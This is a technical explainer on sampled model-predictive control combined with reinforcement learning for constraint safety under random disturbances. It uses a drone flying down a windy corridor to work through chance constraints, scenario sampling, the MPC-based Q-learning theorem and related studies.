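# Sampled model-predictive control as a safety layer for reinforcement learning under random disturbances

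## The control problem and the terms needed to state it

Model-predictive control (MPC) steers a system by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At each step, a computer predicts the effects of different action sequences, picks the lowest-cost sequence that satisfies the constraints, carries out only its first action, and plans again from the resulting state. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the costs or rewards observed while acting to improve a rule for choosing actions. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann et al., 2025) describes the two methods' strengths as nearly complementary: safety is difficult to ensure with RL, whereas MPC can guarantee that constraints hold, at least relative to a particular model of the environment. That makes MPC a natural safety layer for a learner. When random disturbances make the system's future uncertain,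 a common approach is to plan against a set of sampled futures.

### A drone in a corridor

A small drone, for example, must fly down a corridor two metres wide in gusting wind without touching the walls. Over many flights, it should also learn to use less battery. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a closely related task, in which a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) has to approach a corner where a wall meets the floor while a constant wind pushes it toward both surfaces.

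The drone's state $s$ collects its position and velocity, the action $a$ is the command to the rotors, and the disturbance $w$ is the gust, a random input that the controller does not choose. One equation then describes the system:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t).$$

Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2025), in *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from this equation. They assume that the designer knows $f$ and has enough sample sequences of $w$, for instance from historical records, but does not have to write down the probability distribution of $w$.

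The safe set $C$ contains the states in which the drone is clear of the walls. A function $h$ that is nonnegative exactly on this set describes it compactly. If $y$ is the drone's sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and we ignore the drone's own width, then $h(s) = 1 - |y|$ will do: it equals 1 in the middle of the corridor, 0 at either wall and less than 0 beyond. (Add a limit on how much $h$ may fall in one step, and $h$ becomes a control barrier function, a common tool for keeping a system inside its safe set.)

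A policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps the current state to an action. Each step has a cost $\ell(s,a)$, here the battery energy it uses, and two functions summarise what a policy will cost in the long run. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total cost from state $s$ onward if the drone follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total cost if the drone first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ after that:

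$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \ell(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_w\big[V^\pi(f(s,a,w))\big].$$

Suppose $V^\pi$ is 50 joules at the drone's present state and $Q^\pi$ for a gentle left turn is 46. Turning left and then following $\pi$ would save 4 joules on average, so the policy can be improved. No such saving exists under the best possible policy, and $V^*(s) = \min_a Q^*(s,a)$. Many RL methods estimate $Q$ from experience and shift the policy toward actions with low $Q$. No formula gives $V$ or $Q$ for a real drone, so the learner estimates them by adjusting the parameters of a function approximator, usually a neural network.

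### One cycle of predictive control

Let the controller run ten times a second and look ten steps ahead. A cycle begins with a measurement: the drone is, say, 30 centimetres left of the centreline and drifting further left. Next comes prediction. For any candidate sequence of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$, the controller starts from the measured state and applies $f$ repeatedly, which yields a predicted trajectory $x_0, \dots, x_N$ over the horizon of $N$ steps. Then the controller optimises, searching for the sequence that solves

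$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V^{\mathrm f}(x_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 = s_t,\;\; x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k,w_k),\;\; x_k \in C,$$

with every $u_k$ within the limits of the rotors. It applies $u_0$, throws the rest of the plan away, and a tenth of a second later measures again and repeats.

The controller discards nine tenths of every plan because by the next cycle a gust has already moved the drone, and the new measurement contains information that no earlier prediction could have used. The term $V^{\mathrm f}$ is the terminal cost, an estimate of all cost beyond the horizon. Without it (or a constraint on the final state), the lowest-cost one-second plan may well end with the drone travelling fast toward a wall that it would hit just afterwards. A good terminal cost also lets the designer use a shorter horizon, which is easier to optimise in a tenth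 of a second.

Two weaknesses of the cycle recur in the literature. The first is that a plan made of fixed actions leaves out the corrections that later cycles will make, so its predictions under noise can be unrealistically pessimistic, as Reiter and colleagues point out. The second is that the optimisation may have no solution. If a gust throws the drone so close to a wall that every action sequence leads outside $C$, the solver returns no plan and the drone has no command to execute. Control theorists call a scheme recursively feasible if a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step. Where they cannot prove this, they often add slack variables, which allow the plan to break constraints but penalise each violation.

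### Why certain safety is out of reach

The optimisation problem above contains the future gusts $w_k$, which are unknown when the plan is made. Planning for the worst gust works only if gust size has a limit, and the standard turbulence models do not set one. Aircraft engineers use the Dryden and von Kármán models, which *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) applies to quadrotors and describes as Gaussian. A Gaussian distribution gives a nonzero probability to gusts above any given size.

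A small chance of violation at each step adds up over many steps. Suppose that at each step, independently of the others, gusts leave the drone's sideways position normally distributed around the centreline with a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. The walls are then four standard deviations from the centreline, and the chance of being past one of them at a given step is about 1 in 16,000. At ten steps a second, the chance of at least one violation reaches one half after about 18 minutes and 90% after about an hour. More generally, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) state in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* that unbounded disturbances almost surely drive the state out of any bounded set eventually.

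There are exceptions, though they do not help the drone much. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) shows that a bound on the risk over an infinitely long run can hold under unbounded noise if the effect of the noise dies away fast enough, for example because its variance shrinks over time. Gusts in a corridor keep coming, so the drone does not meet this condition. Since no real gust is infinitely strong, one could also cut the distribution off at some maximum. That restores certainty in theory, but a maximum large enough to be credible may force the drone to stay close to the centreline, or leave no feasible plan at all.

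A chance constraint bounds the probability of failure by requiring a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, as in $\mathbb{P}[s_{t+1} \in C] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. It ignores the size of a violation, so ending up a millimetre past the wall counts the same as ending up a metre past it. Sun and colleagues therefore impose a stricter condition by constraining the conditional value-at-risk, which is roughly the average loss over the worst $\varepsilon$ share of outcomes. If the loss is the distance past the wall (negative while the drone is inside), keeping this average at or below zero implies the chance constraint and also accounts for the size of violations.

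### Three requirements that share a percentage

"Safe with 95% probability" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. It can refer to the next step: given the state measured now, the next state lies in $C$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This is a stagewise chance constraint. It can refer to the average share of unsafe steps over a long period of $T$ steps:

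$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(s_t \notin C)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Or it can refer to a whole run of $N$ steps, all of which must be safe together:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[s_1 \in C, \dots, s_N \in C\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

This last form is a joint chance constraint, which Wang and Gros (2021) call "mission-wide" in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*.

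Two hypothetical controllers show how much the next-step and run-wide requirements differ. Both fly 30-step runs, and a drone that leaves the corridor can keep flying. Under controller A, each step has a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. Under controller B, 19 flights in 20 are safe throughout, and in the other one the drone is outside the corridor for all 30 steps. Both controllers average 5% unsafe steps, but only 21% of A's flights are free of violations ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$), against 95% of B's. Controller A therefore meets the next-step requirement everywhere but fails the run-wide one badly, while B meets the run-wide requirement but fails the next-step one during its bad flights, when the next state is certain to be unsafe.

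The right requirement depends on what a violation does. *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) argues for the average share in uses such as building climate control, where a room may occasionally be too warm without much harm, and wind turbines, whose blades wear out if high stresses occur too often. For a drone, one violation can be a crash, and the operator cares about the whole run.

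A similar confusion arises in RL, where the usual safe-RL formulation bounds the expected sum of a safety cost over an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a bound implies run-wide safety if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, if the cost is 1 for each unsafe step, the sum is the number of unsafe steps. Its expected value is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so a bound on the expected number also bounds the probability. The converse does not hold, since controller B leaves the corridor in only 5% of its flights but averages 1.5 unsafe steps per flight.

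The same comparison, written as a formula, is Boole's inequality (also called the union bound). The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{some } s_k \notin C\big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{P}\big[s_k \notin C\big] \;\le\; N \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \;=\; \varepsilon.$$

A designer who wants a run-wide risk of at most $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow each step a risk of $\varepsilon/N$. For a 5% risk over 30 steps, this is about 0.17% per step, or one in 600. Airaldi and colleagues divide the risk over their horizon in this way. The inequality is appealing largely because it does not require the gusts to be independent.

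Boole's inequality is more conservative when violations cluster. If they were independent, the exact allowance would be 0.171% per step instead of 0.167%, so the inequality would be only slightly conservative. Controller B is at the other extreme, with a 5% risk both at each step and over the whole run, so the inequality would require a per-step risk thirty times smaller than necessary. Wang and Gros mainly object that the per-step allowance ignores the correlation between real violations over time and, on long missions, shrinks until the chance constraint is in effect a hard one. A five-minute flight at ten steps a second has 3,000 steps, so a 5% risk over the flight allows a risk of only one in 60,000 per step.

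It also matters when the probability is calculated. A policy with a 95% chance at take-off of completing the run safely may have a much lower chance halfway down the corridor if a gust has pushed the drone into a worse position. Fiacchini and colleagues compare this to a car journey, where assurances about flat tyres given before departure are useless after a puncture. They propose that the controller plan from the measured state and, when it has to loosen the constraints, loosen them as little as possible. Sun and colleagues instead impose the constraints on a nominal trajectory that is never reset to the measured state. This keeps the optimisation solvable under every disturbance, but the guarantee covers only the probability calculated at the start of the flight. Both approaches are reasonable, but their probabilities are not comparable because they are calculated at different times.

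### Two things a controller can sample

For most systems, a chance constraint is too hard to evaluate exactly, but sampling makes it manageable. In the scenario approach that Schildbach and colleagues use, the controller samples a number of gust sequences at each step and predicts the trajectory that a candidate action sequence would produce under each one. Each gust sequence, with its predicted trajectory, is a scenario. The model $f$ and the actions are the same in every scenario, and only the gusts differ. If the controller samples 200 gust sequences, it accepts only action sequences that keep all 200 trajectories inside the safe set. Theorems relate the number of scenarios to the probability that the chosen action sequence fails under a new gust sequence.

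The other practice is to sample the model itself. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, do not assume that anyone knows $f$. They train an ensemble of five neural networks on the recorded flights, so to speak, of simulated robots, giving each network its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a distribution over next states instead of a single prediction. To produce one trajectory, the planner picks a network and draws the next state from it, step after step. Both practices go by the name of planning with a sampled model, though they answer different questions. (Some MPC solvers also draw random action sequences and keep the cheap ones. That is a way of searching for a plan and has nothing to do with uncertainty about the world.)

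This difference matches the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as the next gust. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the system that more data could remove, such as not knowing how much thrust the rotors produce on a half-empty battery. In the ensemble, the spread of each network's output represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Gust scenarios run through a single known $f$ cover only aleatoric uncertainty. If that $f$ overstates the thrust by a tenth, all 200 scenarios contain the same error, and drawing more scenarios will not reveal it.

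The predicted deviation also depends on how the planner samples the ensemble. Chua and colleagues consider both picking a new network at every step and keeping the same network for the whole trajectory. Suppose two equally plausible networks predict a steady drift of 2 centimetres per step, one to the left and the other to the right. Keeping the same network puts the drone 50 centimetres to the left or right after 25 steps. Picking a new one each time lets the errors partly cancel, so the typical deviation is only 10 centimetres. The first figure is more realistic because the true drift does not change direction at random. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless pick a new network at every step. Their planner also has to learn the safe set from a sensor that labels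 nearby states as safe or unsafe.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not always clear. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that it often depends on the chosen class of models. If the drone is given a sensor that measures the air upstream, a richer model can predict part of what had counted as random gust. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from ordinary operation reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. Something similar could happen in the corridor. A drone that always keeps to the middle may never learn, however many flights it logs, how the air behaves close to the walls, where its safety margin depends on that knowledge.

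Engineers have built controllers for this kind of problem in three ways. Airaldi and colleagues use the predictive controller itself as the policy, so that learning adjusts the terms of the optimisation problem. A second design leaves the learned policy unconstrained and adds a safety filter after it, a separate module that changes any proposed action it cannot certify as safe. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that such filters can guarantee safety but object that they do not directly address how to find the best policy under the constraint. In the third design, Kaypak and colleagues also learn the model and use it to plan. The designs differ in how much safety a finite number of samples guarantees at one step, how much of that guarantee holds over a whole run, whether it survives the exploration and parameter changes that learning involves, and how much of it remains when the model behind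 the samples is wrong.

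## Using the predictive controller as the policy and the value function

In *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, Gros and Zanon (2019) proposed replacing the reinforcement learner's usual neural network with an MPC problem. The learner then adjusts weights in the controller's cost, coefficients in its model and margins in its constraints.

Their case starts from the fact that MPC's performance depends on a model that is never exactly right. Gros and Zanon proved that a controller with a wrong model can still choose the best action if its cost function compensates for the model's errors. Process engineers had used a related method for years, correcting a plant optimiser's cost function when its model had the wrong structure. A designer can therefore keep a model simple enough to optimise over in a tenth of a second and let RL compensate for what the model leaves out. Learning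 also starts from a controller that can already fly the drone, unlike a network with random weights. Reiter and colleagues also argue against training a network and then checking its actions with a robust MPC scheme. That approach requires a robust MPC scheme to begin with, and they consider it debatable whether training the network is more effective than training the scheme itself.

### One optimisation problem, three functions

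The learnable problem has the same form as the drone's planning problem, except that parameters $\theta$ appear throughout:

$$V_\theta(s)=\min_{u,\;\sigma\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big(\ell_\theta(x_k,u_k)+w\,\sigma_k\big)+\gamma^N\big(V^{\mathrm f}_\theta(x_N)+w\,\sigma_N\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=s,\quad x_{k+1}=f_\theta(x_k,u_k),\quad h_\theta(x_k)\ge-\sigma_k,$$

with every $u_k$ within the rotor limits. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later costs count for less. Each unit of slack $\sigma_k$ costs $w$.

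This one problem supplies all three functions that reinforcement learning uses. Its optimal cost is the value function $V_\theta(s)$, and the first action of the optimal plan is the policy $\pi_\theta(s)$. To get the action-value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, the solver fixes the first action at $a$ and optimises over the rest. Suppose the drone's lowest-energy plan uses 45 joules and begins with a gentle left turn. Then $V_\theta$ is 45 and the policy is to turn gently left. If the lowest-energy plan that begins by flying straight on uses 47 joules, then $Q_\theta$ for flying straight on is 47.

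The relations $V_\theta(s)=\min_a Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $\pi_\theta(s)=\arg\min_a Q_\theta(s,a)$ hold for any parameters $\theta$, so the policy and the value function always agree with each other. A learner with separate networks for the two has to be trained to make them agree. However, the value function may not match the real system. The 45 joules are a prediction, and if the real flight uses 60, learning has to correct the error.

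Slack variables keep the solver from failing, as in ordinary MPC, and here they also keep the value function finite. With hard constraints, a single violation would make it infinite, and no learning rule can use an infinite value. Gros and Zanon therefore give violations a finite penalty. If the penalty is high enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution.

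### How a wrong model can give the right action

Let $Q^*$ and $V^*$ be the true optimal functions for the real drone, and let $\hat s^+$ be the next state that the wrong model predicts. Consider a controller that looks one step ahead and uses $V^*$ as its terminal cost. It assigns to action $a$ the stage cost plus $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(\hat s^+)]$. We want this total to equal $Q^*(s,a)$, and the only term still free is the stage cost. Solving for it gives

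$$\hat\ell(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat s^+)\mid s,a\big].$$

Say the drone can steer left or right, and the true optimal action-values are 4 joules for left and 5 for right, so left is better. There is no discount, and each action uses 1 joule immediately. The wrong model predicts that the best continuation uses 6 joules after steering left and 1 joule after steering right. With the real stage cost, the controller compares $1+6=7$ with $1+1=2$ and wrongly steers right. The modified stage costs are $4-6=-2$ for left and $5-1=4$ for right, so the controller compares $-2+6=4$ with $4+1=5$ and steers left.

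Both totals are now correct, but the predicted next states are as wrong as before. One of the modified stage costs is $-2$, so the stage cost no longer measures the energy an action uses. Negative stage costs are a problem for the standard stability proofs, so Gros and Zanon add a term that depends only on the initial state. In the example, adding 3 to both stage costs and subtracting 3 at the start makes the stage costs positive without changing the choice between left and right.

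The argument extends to longer horizons because most of the terms cancel. For a deterministic model, insert $\hat\ell$ at every step of an $N$-step plan and add the terminal cost $\gamma^N V^*(x_N)$. Each $V^*(x_k)$ that one step subtracts can be paired with the $Q^*(x_k,u_k)$ that the next step adds, and the total becomes

$$Q^*(x_0,u_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big[Q^*(x_k,u_k)-V^*(x_k)\big].$$

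Each bracket is the extra cost of taking $u_k$ instead of the best action in state $x_k$, so it is never negative and is zero for the best action. The optimiser therefore sets every bracket to zero and minimises the remaining term, $Q^*(x_0,u_0)$, by choosing the truly optimal first action.

The core of the 2019 theorem is that, with the modified stage cost and $V^*$ as the terminal cost, the MPC scheme returns the true optimal policy and optimal value function for any horizon $N$. The scheme also returns $Q^*$ for every action after which the model predicts a finite expected $V^*$. The model may be random, for example by branching into a finite set of scenarios, but the optimisation must then run over policies, which can react to what happens, rather than over one fixed sequence of actions. If the model is exact, the modified stage cost equals the real one.

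The theorem holds only for states from which the expected value of $V^*$ stays finite at every predicted step when the truly optimal policy is applied in the wrong model. If the drone incurred an infinite penalty for touching a wall, unbounded gusts would make $V^*$ infinite everywhere, and the theorem would apply to no state. With a finite penalty the theorem applies again, but it then guarantees the best trade-off between energy and violations at that penalty, which is a different requirement from a chance constraint.

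A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how much the terminal cost can matter. The true system is $s^+=s+a$, and the stage cost is $s^2+2a^2$ with no discount. The best policy is $a=-0.5s$, with $V^*(s)=2s^2$. For the wrong model $\hat s^+=2s+a$, the formula gives the modified stage cost $-5s^2-4sa+2a^2$. With $2s^2$ as its terminal cost, the controller returns $a=-0.5s$ over any finite horizon, as expected. However, under the wrong model, this policy makes the predicted state grow by 50% at each step.

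Suppose the terminal cost is 5% too high, at $2.1s^2$. With a horizon of one step, the controller returns $a=-0.54s$, and its cost on the real system is only 0.3% above the optimum. With a horizon of ten steps, it returns $a=-1.32s$, and its cost is two and a half times the optimum. A longer horizon normally makes MPC less sensitive to its terminal cost, but here it has the opposite effect because the model is unstable under the optimal policy. Gros and Zanon therefore call it highly desirable for the discounted terminal value to fade as the horizon grows, though the theorem does not require it.

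### Learning from the gap between predicted and observed cost

Nobody knows $Q^*$ and $V^*$ in advance, so the designer cannot simply compute the modified stage cost. Gros and Zanon instead adjust $\theta$ by Q-learning, a standard RL method. After each real step from $s$ to $s^+$, the learner computes the temporal-difference error

$$\delta=\ell(s,a)+\gamma V_\theta(s^+)-Q_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\ell$ now includes the penalty for any violation, and changes the parameters by

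$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

with a small step size $\alpha$. Suppose the controller predicted a total of 46 joules for flying straight on. The drone does so and uses 3 joules, and the controller then predicts 48 joules from the new state. Without a discount, $\delta=3+48-46=5$ joules. The prediction was 5 joules too low, judged by what the drone has since observed, so the update moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises $Q_\theta$.

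A change in $\theta$ alters both the cost of a plan and the choice of plan. At the optimum, though, a slight change of plan has no first-order effect on cost, so $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta$ includes only the direct effect of $\theta$. It equals the gradient with respect to $\theta$ of the Lagrangian, which is the cost plus each constraint times its multiplier. A multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost rises as its constraint tightens. Most solvers already compute the multipliers, so finding the gradient takes almost no extra computation.

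For instance, let $\theta$ contain a margin $m$ that keeps the planned path away from the walls through the constraint $|y_k|\le 1-m$. If the plan reaches this limit at one point, with a multiplier of 20 joules per metre, the derivative of $Q_\theta$ with respect to $m$ is 20. With $\alpha=0.0002$, the error of 5 joules widens the margin by $0.0002\times5\times20=0.02$ metres. If the plan does not reach the limit, the multiplier is zero and the margin does not change.

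The update widens the margin by 2 centimetres wherever the 5 joules came from. A wider margin would be sensible if a gust had pushed the drone toward the wall, but not if the battery were ageing.

Single steps are noisy, and *Second-Order MPC-Based Distributed Q-Learning* (2025) describes averaging the update over several recent steps to estimate the gradient better. Each update also requires two optimisations, one for $Q_\theta$ at the old state and one for $V_\theta$ at the new one. *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC* (Zanon, Gros and Bemporad, 2019) shows why the second optimisation should not be replaced by taking the new state's value from the remaining $N-1$ steps of the old plan. If the model is correct, the two sides of the comparison are then identical, so $\delta$ is zero whatever the terminal cost and the learner never corrects a bad one.

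A gradient step can also produce a stage cost that has no minimum, which leaves the planning problem ill-defined. To prevent this, their algorithm restricts each update to parameters that keep the stage and terminal costs bowl-shaped. It also fits $\theta$ fully to a batch of data at each update instead of taking one gradient step.

A close fit to $Q^*$ does not guarantee a good policy, as Gros and Zanon acknowledge, because a small error in $Q_\theta$ can change which action has the lowest estimated cost. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by adjusting $\theta$ directly to lower the policy's cost. They need the derivative of the optimal action, which the shortcut through the Lagrangian does not provide. According to *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), solving a linear system derived from the optimality conditions gives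 this derivative.

These derivatives do not exist everywhere. $Q_\theta$ can have a kink where a constraint is about to become active. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that such points rarely matter, since in a well-formulated problem they make up a vanishing share of states and RL averages over states. The problem is harder when the policy jumps between extremes, such as full left and full right. The derivative of the action may then not exist, but $Q_\theta$ usually stays continuous, so Q-learning remains usable. For problems with no usable derivatives, *Soft MPCritic* (2026) uses a planner that draws random action sequences and weights them by cost. It trains the planner's terminal action-value function on values the planner computes.

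### A model that predicts well and a model that decides well

The theorem puts the whole correction into the costs, but it can also go into the model. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, keep the real stage cost and ask which models then lead to optimal decisions. For a model $\hat f$ that predicts a single next state, they show that it is enough if

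$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s^+)\mid s,a\big]-V^*\big(\hat f(s,a)\big)=\Delta$$

with the same constant $\Delta$ for every state and action. The model may misstate the future cost, provided that it does so by the same amount everywhere, because a constant error does not change the ranking of the actions. Ordinary system identification, which fits a model to recorded data, aims at something else. It usually looks for the model that predicts the average next state, or for the one that makes the data most likely.

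Suppose an action takes the drone to an average distance of 30 centimetres from the wall, and gusts shift it 20 centimetres toward or away from the wall with equal probability. Let the optimal remaining cost be 40 joules at 50 centimetres, 44 joules at 30, and 80 joules at 10, where the drone has to brake hard. The true expected cost is $(40+80)/2=60$ joules. A model that predicts the average position perfectly gives a cost of 44 joules, which is 16 too low. In the middle of the corridor, where the remaining cost hardly varies with position, the same model's cost estimate is almost exactly right. The model therefore underestimates the cost of flying near the wall. A model that predicted the position between 10 and 30 centimetres from the wall at which the remaining cost is 60 joules would be less accurate about position but lead to a better decision.

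Anand and colleagues prove that a deterministic model giving optimal decisions exists in general, even for a random system. If $V^*$ is continuous and the possible next states form one connected set, the model can also be chosen to predict only next states that could really occur. This supports using deterministic planning, which takes little computation, but only with respect to expected cost. The paper does not specifically address safety or whether constraints hold.

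A simulation of a battery used to buy and sell electricity illustrates the problem. The stored energy changes by the amount traded plus a random imbalance, and buying costs twice what selling earns. A model without the random term predicts the average perfectly, yet the policy based on it differs clearly from the optimal one, because the best strategy repeatedly runs the battery down to its lower limit. In a second simulation, based on data from a house in Trondheim, MPC controls four heat pumps. Its model again differs from the simulated house only by omitting the noise. Adjusting that model by Q-learning improved a combined measure of electricity cost and comfort by about 9%.

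The two aims do not always conflict. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the model that predicts the average is optimal. It is also nearly optimal for many tracking tasks, in which the controller holds a smooth system close to a target. Ordinary identification should therefore work well for a drone that hovers in the middle of the corridor. The aims conflict when the best behaviour runs close to a limit or when the cost changes abruptly, which tends to happen when the drone cuts a corner to save battery.

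### From a proof of existence to a working controller

One objection to the 2019 theorem is that its modified stage cost contains $Q^*$, and anyone who knew $Q^*$ could choose the action that minimizes it without using MPC. Gros and Zanon also concede that in most non-trivial applications no $\theta$ satisfies the conditions exactly, since the modified cost can be far more complex than the quadratic functions designers prefer. Q-learning is also not guaranteed to find the best of the available parameters.

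The theorem still shows that a wrong model does not, in principle, limit how well the controller can perform after its costs are adjusted. A richer set of costs and constraints can therefore bring the controller closer to the optimum. Gros and Zanon note that training a neural network does not guarantee the best parameters either. Experiments are needed to show how close learning gets in practice.

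Their main experiment simulates an industrial evaporator, which has to keep the concentration of its product above a quality limit while flows and temperatures fluctuate. They started from a controller that an earlier method had tuned for the model without fluctuations. Q-learning lowered the cost by about 7%, mainly by keeping the concentration further above the limit. When they removed the fluctuations, so that the model was exact, learning left the parameters essentially unchanged, which suggests that the 7% came from compensating for the fluctuations missing from the model. The starting point mattered a great deal, however. When learning started from a naive initial guess, performance improved, but the parameters had not converged after 100,000 samples.

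*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger problem, tuning the walking controller of a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. Planning for a humanoid already takes nearly all the computing time available, so solving the MPC problem again for every learning step would be too slow. Cai and colleagues instead record the robot walking, start the controller's model from a recorded state and feed it the recorded actions. They add up the predicted costs, including penalties for broken constraints. Learning reduces the squared difference between this sum and the discounted cost that the robot actually accumulated from that state on. The controller goes back to solving the full constrained problem only after training.

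They then pushed the robot sideways three times with 18 newtons for a tenth of a second and twisted it once, over six trials. Compared with the hand-tuned controller it started from, the learned controller reduced the average settling time after a push from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds (standard deviation 0.010 seconds for both), the peak error after a push by 4.8%, and the accumulated excess error by 6.8%. Over the whole walk, the tracking error fell by only 1.3%, and the error in linear momentum rose by 1%. The weights on the terminal cost grew markedly during training, which fits the idea that they compensated for a short horizon.

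These gains are modest and were measured against a single hand-tuned controller. The method also departs from the theory by fitting the cost of the actions that the robot took, whereas $Q_\theta$ assumes the best continuation after the first action. The fitted function is therefore not an estimate of $Q^*$, and the 2019 theorem does not explain why walking should improve. Cai and colleagues prove convergence, but only toward a stationary point of the matching error.

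Airaldi (2026), in *Model-based reinforcement learning for predictive control and optimisation*, reports that MPC-based RL outperformed both conventional and learning-based controllers on several measures in simulations of greenhouse climate control and of traffic lights on motorway ramps. But the method required heavy computation and depended strongly on which parts of the controller the designer made learnable, which must be chosen anew for each problem. Airaldi concludes that real-world use remains limited. Reiter and colleagues had similarly written a year earlier that the theory was solid but that large practical gains across many domains had yet to appear.

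### Correct costs with incorrect trajectories

A second objection, which matters more for safety, is that the theorem covers the optimal cost and the first action but does not require the predicted trajectory to be accurate. Zanon and colleagues show this for a linear system with a quadratic cost and no constraints. Halving every coefficient of the model and multiplying the terminal cost by four leaves $Q_\theta$ exactly the same, because the predicted next state is half as large, its square is a quarter as large, and the factor of four cancels this. No amount of cost data can therefore distinguish the two controllers. Zanon and colleagues conclude that there is "no guarantee (and no need)" for RL to learn a physically meaningful model.

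For performance there is indeed no need. But suppose the true model predicts that the drone will be 120 centimetres from the centreline, 20 centimetres beyond the wall. The halved model predicts 60 centimetres, so a constraint at 100 centimetres accepts the plan. Gros and Zanon anticipate this by making the constraints learnable too, so the learner could move the limit in the halved model to 50 centimetres. However, it learns where the limit belongs from the penalties for violations, so it has to commit some. In their linear example, random disturbances often pushed the system past one of its bounds before learning had adjusted the controller.

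Reiter and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining MPC with learning. The first keeps each part of the controller faithful to what it represents, so the model predicts the real system and the cost function measures the real cost. The second changes any part if doing so improves performance. They warn that this sacrifices explainability, safety and generalisation, particularly when learning may alter the model or the constraints. For example, if a corridor becomes narrower, an engineer using the first approach can update the wall positions in the controller and leave the rest unchanged. The right change is less obvious if learning has altered both the model and the wall positions to compensate for each other.

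A compromise is to fit the model by system identification and let RL adjust only the costs. Zanon and colleagues prove that this loses nothing if the parametrisation is perfect, meaning that the costs can represent $Q^*$ and $V^*$ exactly with the identified model. They add that system identification and RL can interfere with each other if the parametrisation is imperfect or there is too little exploration. Gros and Zanon tried a related restriction in their linear example by freezing the model. Learning then improved the controller mostly by tightening its bounds, and performance was worse than when the model could also change.

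The compromise therefore has a drawback, but there is good reason to accept it in a safety layer, because constraints on sampled flights protect the real drone only to the extent that $f_\theta$ still describes it.

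## Adding sampled disturbances, barrier constraints and a learned terminal cost

Airaldi and colleagues use that compromise in their controller. They keep the model $f$ and the stage cost fixed, and use Q-learning to adjust only the terminal cost and one function inside the safety constraint. The controller also plans with samples of random gusts, which a single predicted trajectory leaves out.

### Planning against many gust sequences at once

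At each step, the controller draws $M$ gust sequences from a known distribution or from past records. Gusts are often correlated in time, so it has to draw each sequence as a whole and then cut it to the length of the plan. Independently drawn gusts would too rarely push in one direction for long.

The controller then predicts the cost of one candidate action sequence under each gust sequence and averages the $M$ costs. This removes the kind of error that made the average-position model underestimate the cost near the wall by 16 joules. In that example, the cost was equally likely to be 40 or 80 joules, so the true mean was 60 joules. Averaging 32 samples estimates that mean with a standard error of about 3.5 joules.

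The controller averages costs over the $M$ sampled futures, but the safety constraint has to hold in every one of them. If the constraint were averaged too, many flights down the middle of the corridor could make up for one that hits the wall.

This makes the optimisation problem much larger. With 200 gust sequences and a horizon of ten steps, the solver handles 2,000 predicted states instead of ten and checks each one against the walls, all within a tenth of a second. Using fewer sequences (a smaller $M$) would weaken the safety guarantee, so Airaldi and colleagues instead shorten the horizon from $N$ steps to a much smaller $\bar N$, which is 1 in their experiment.

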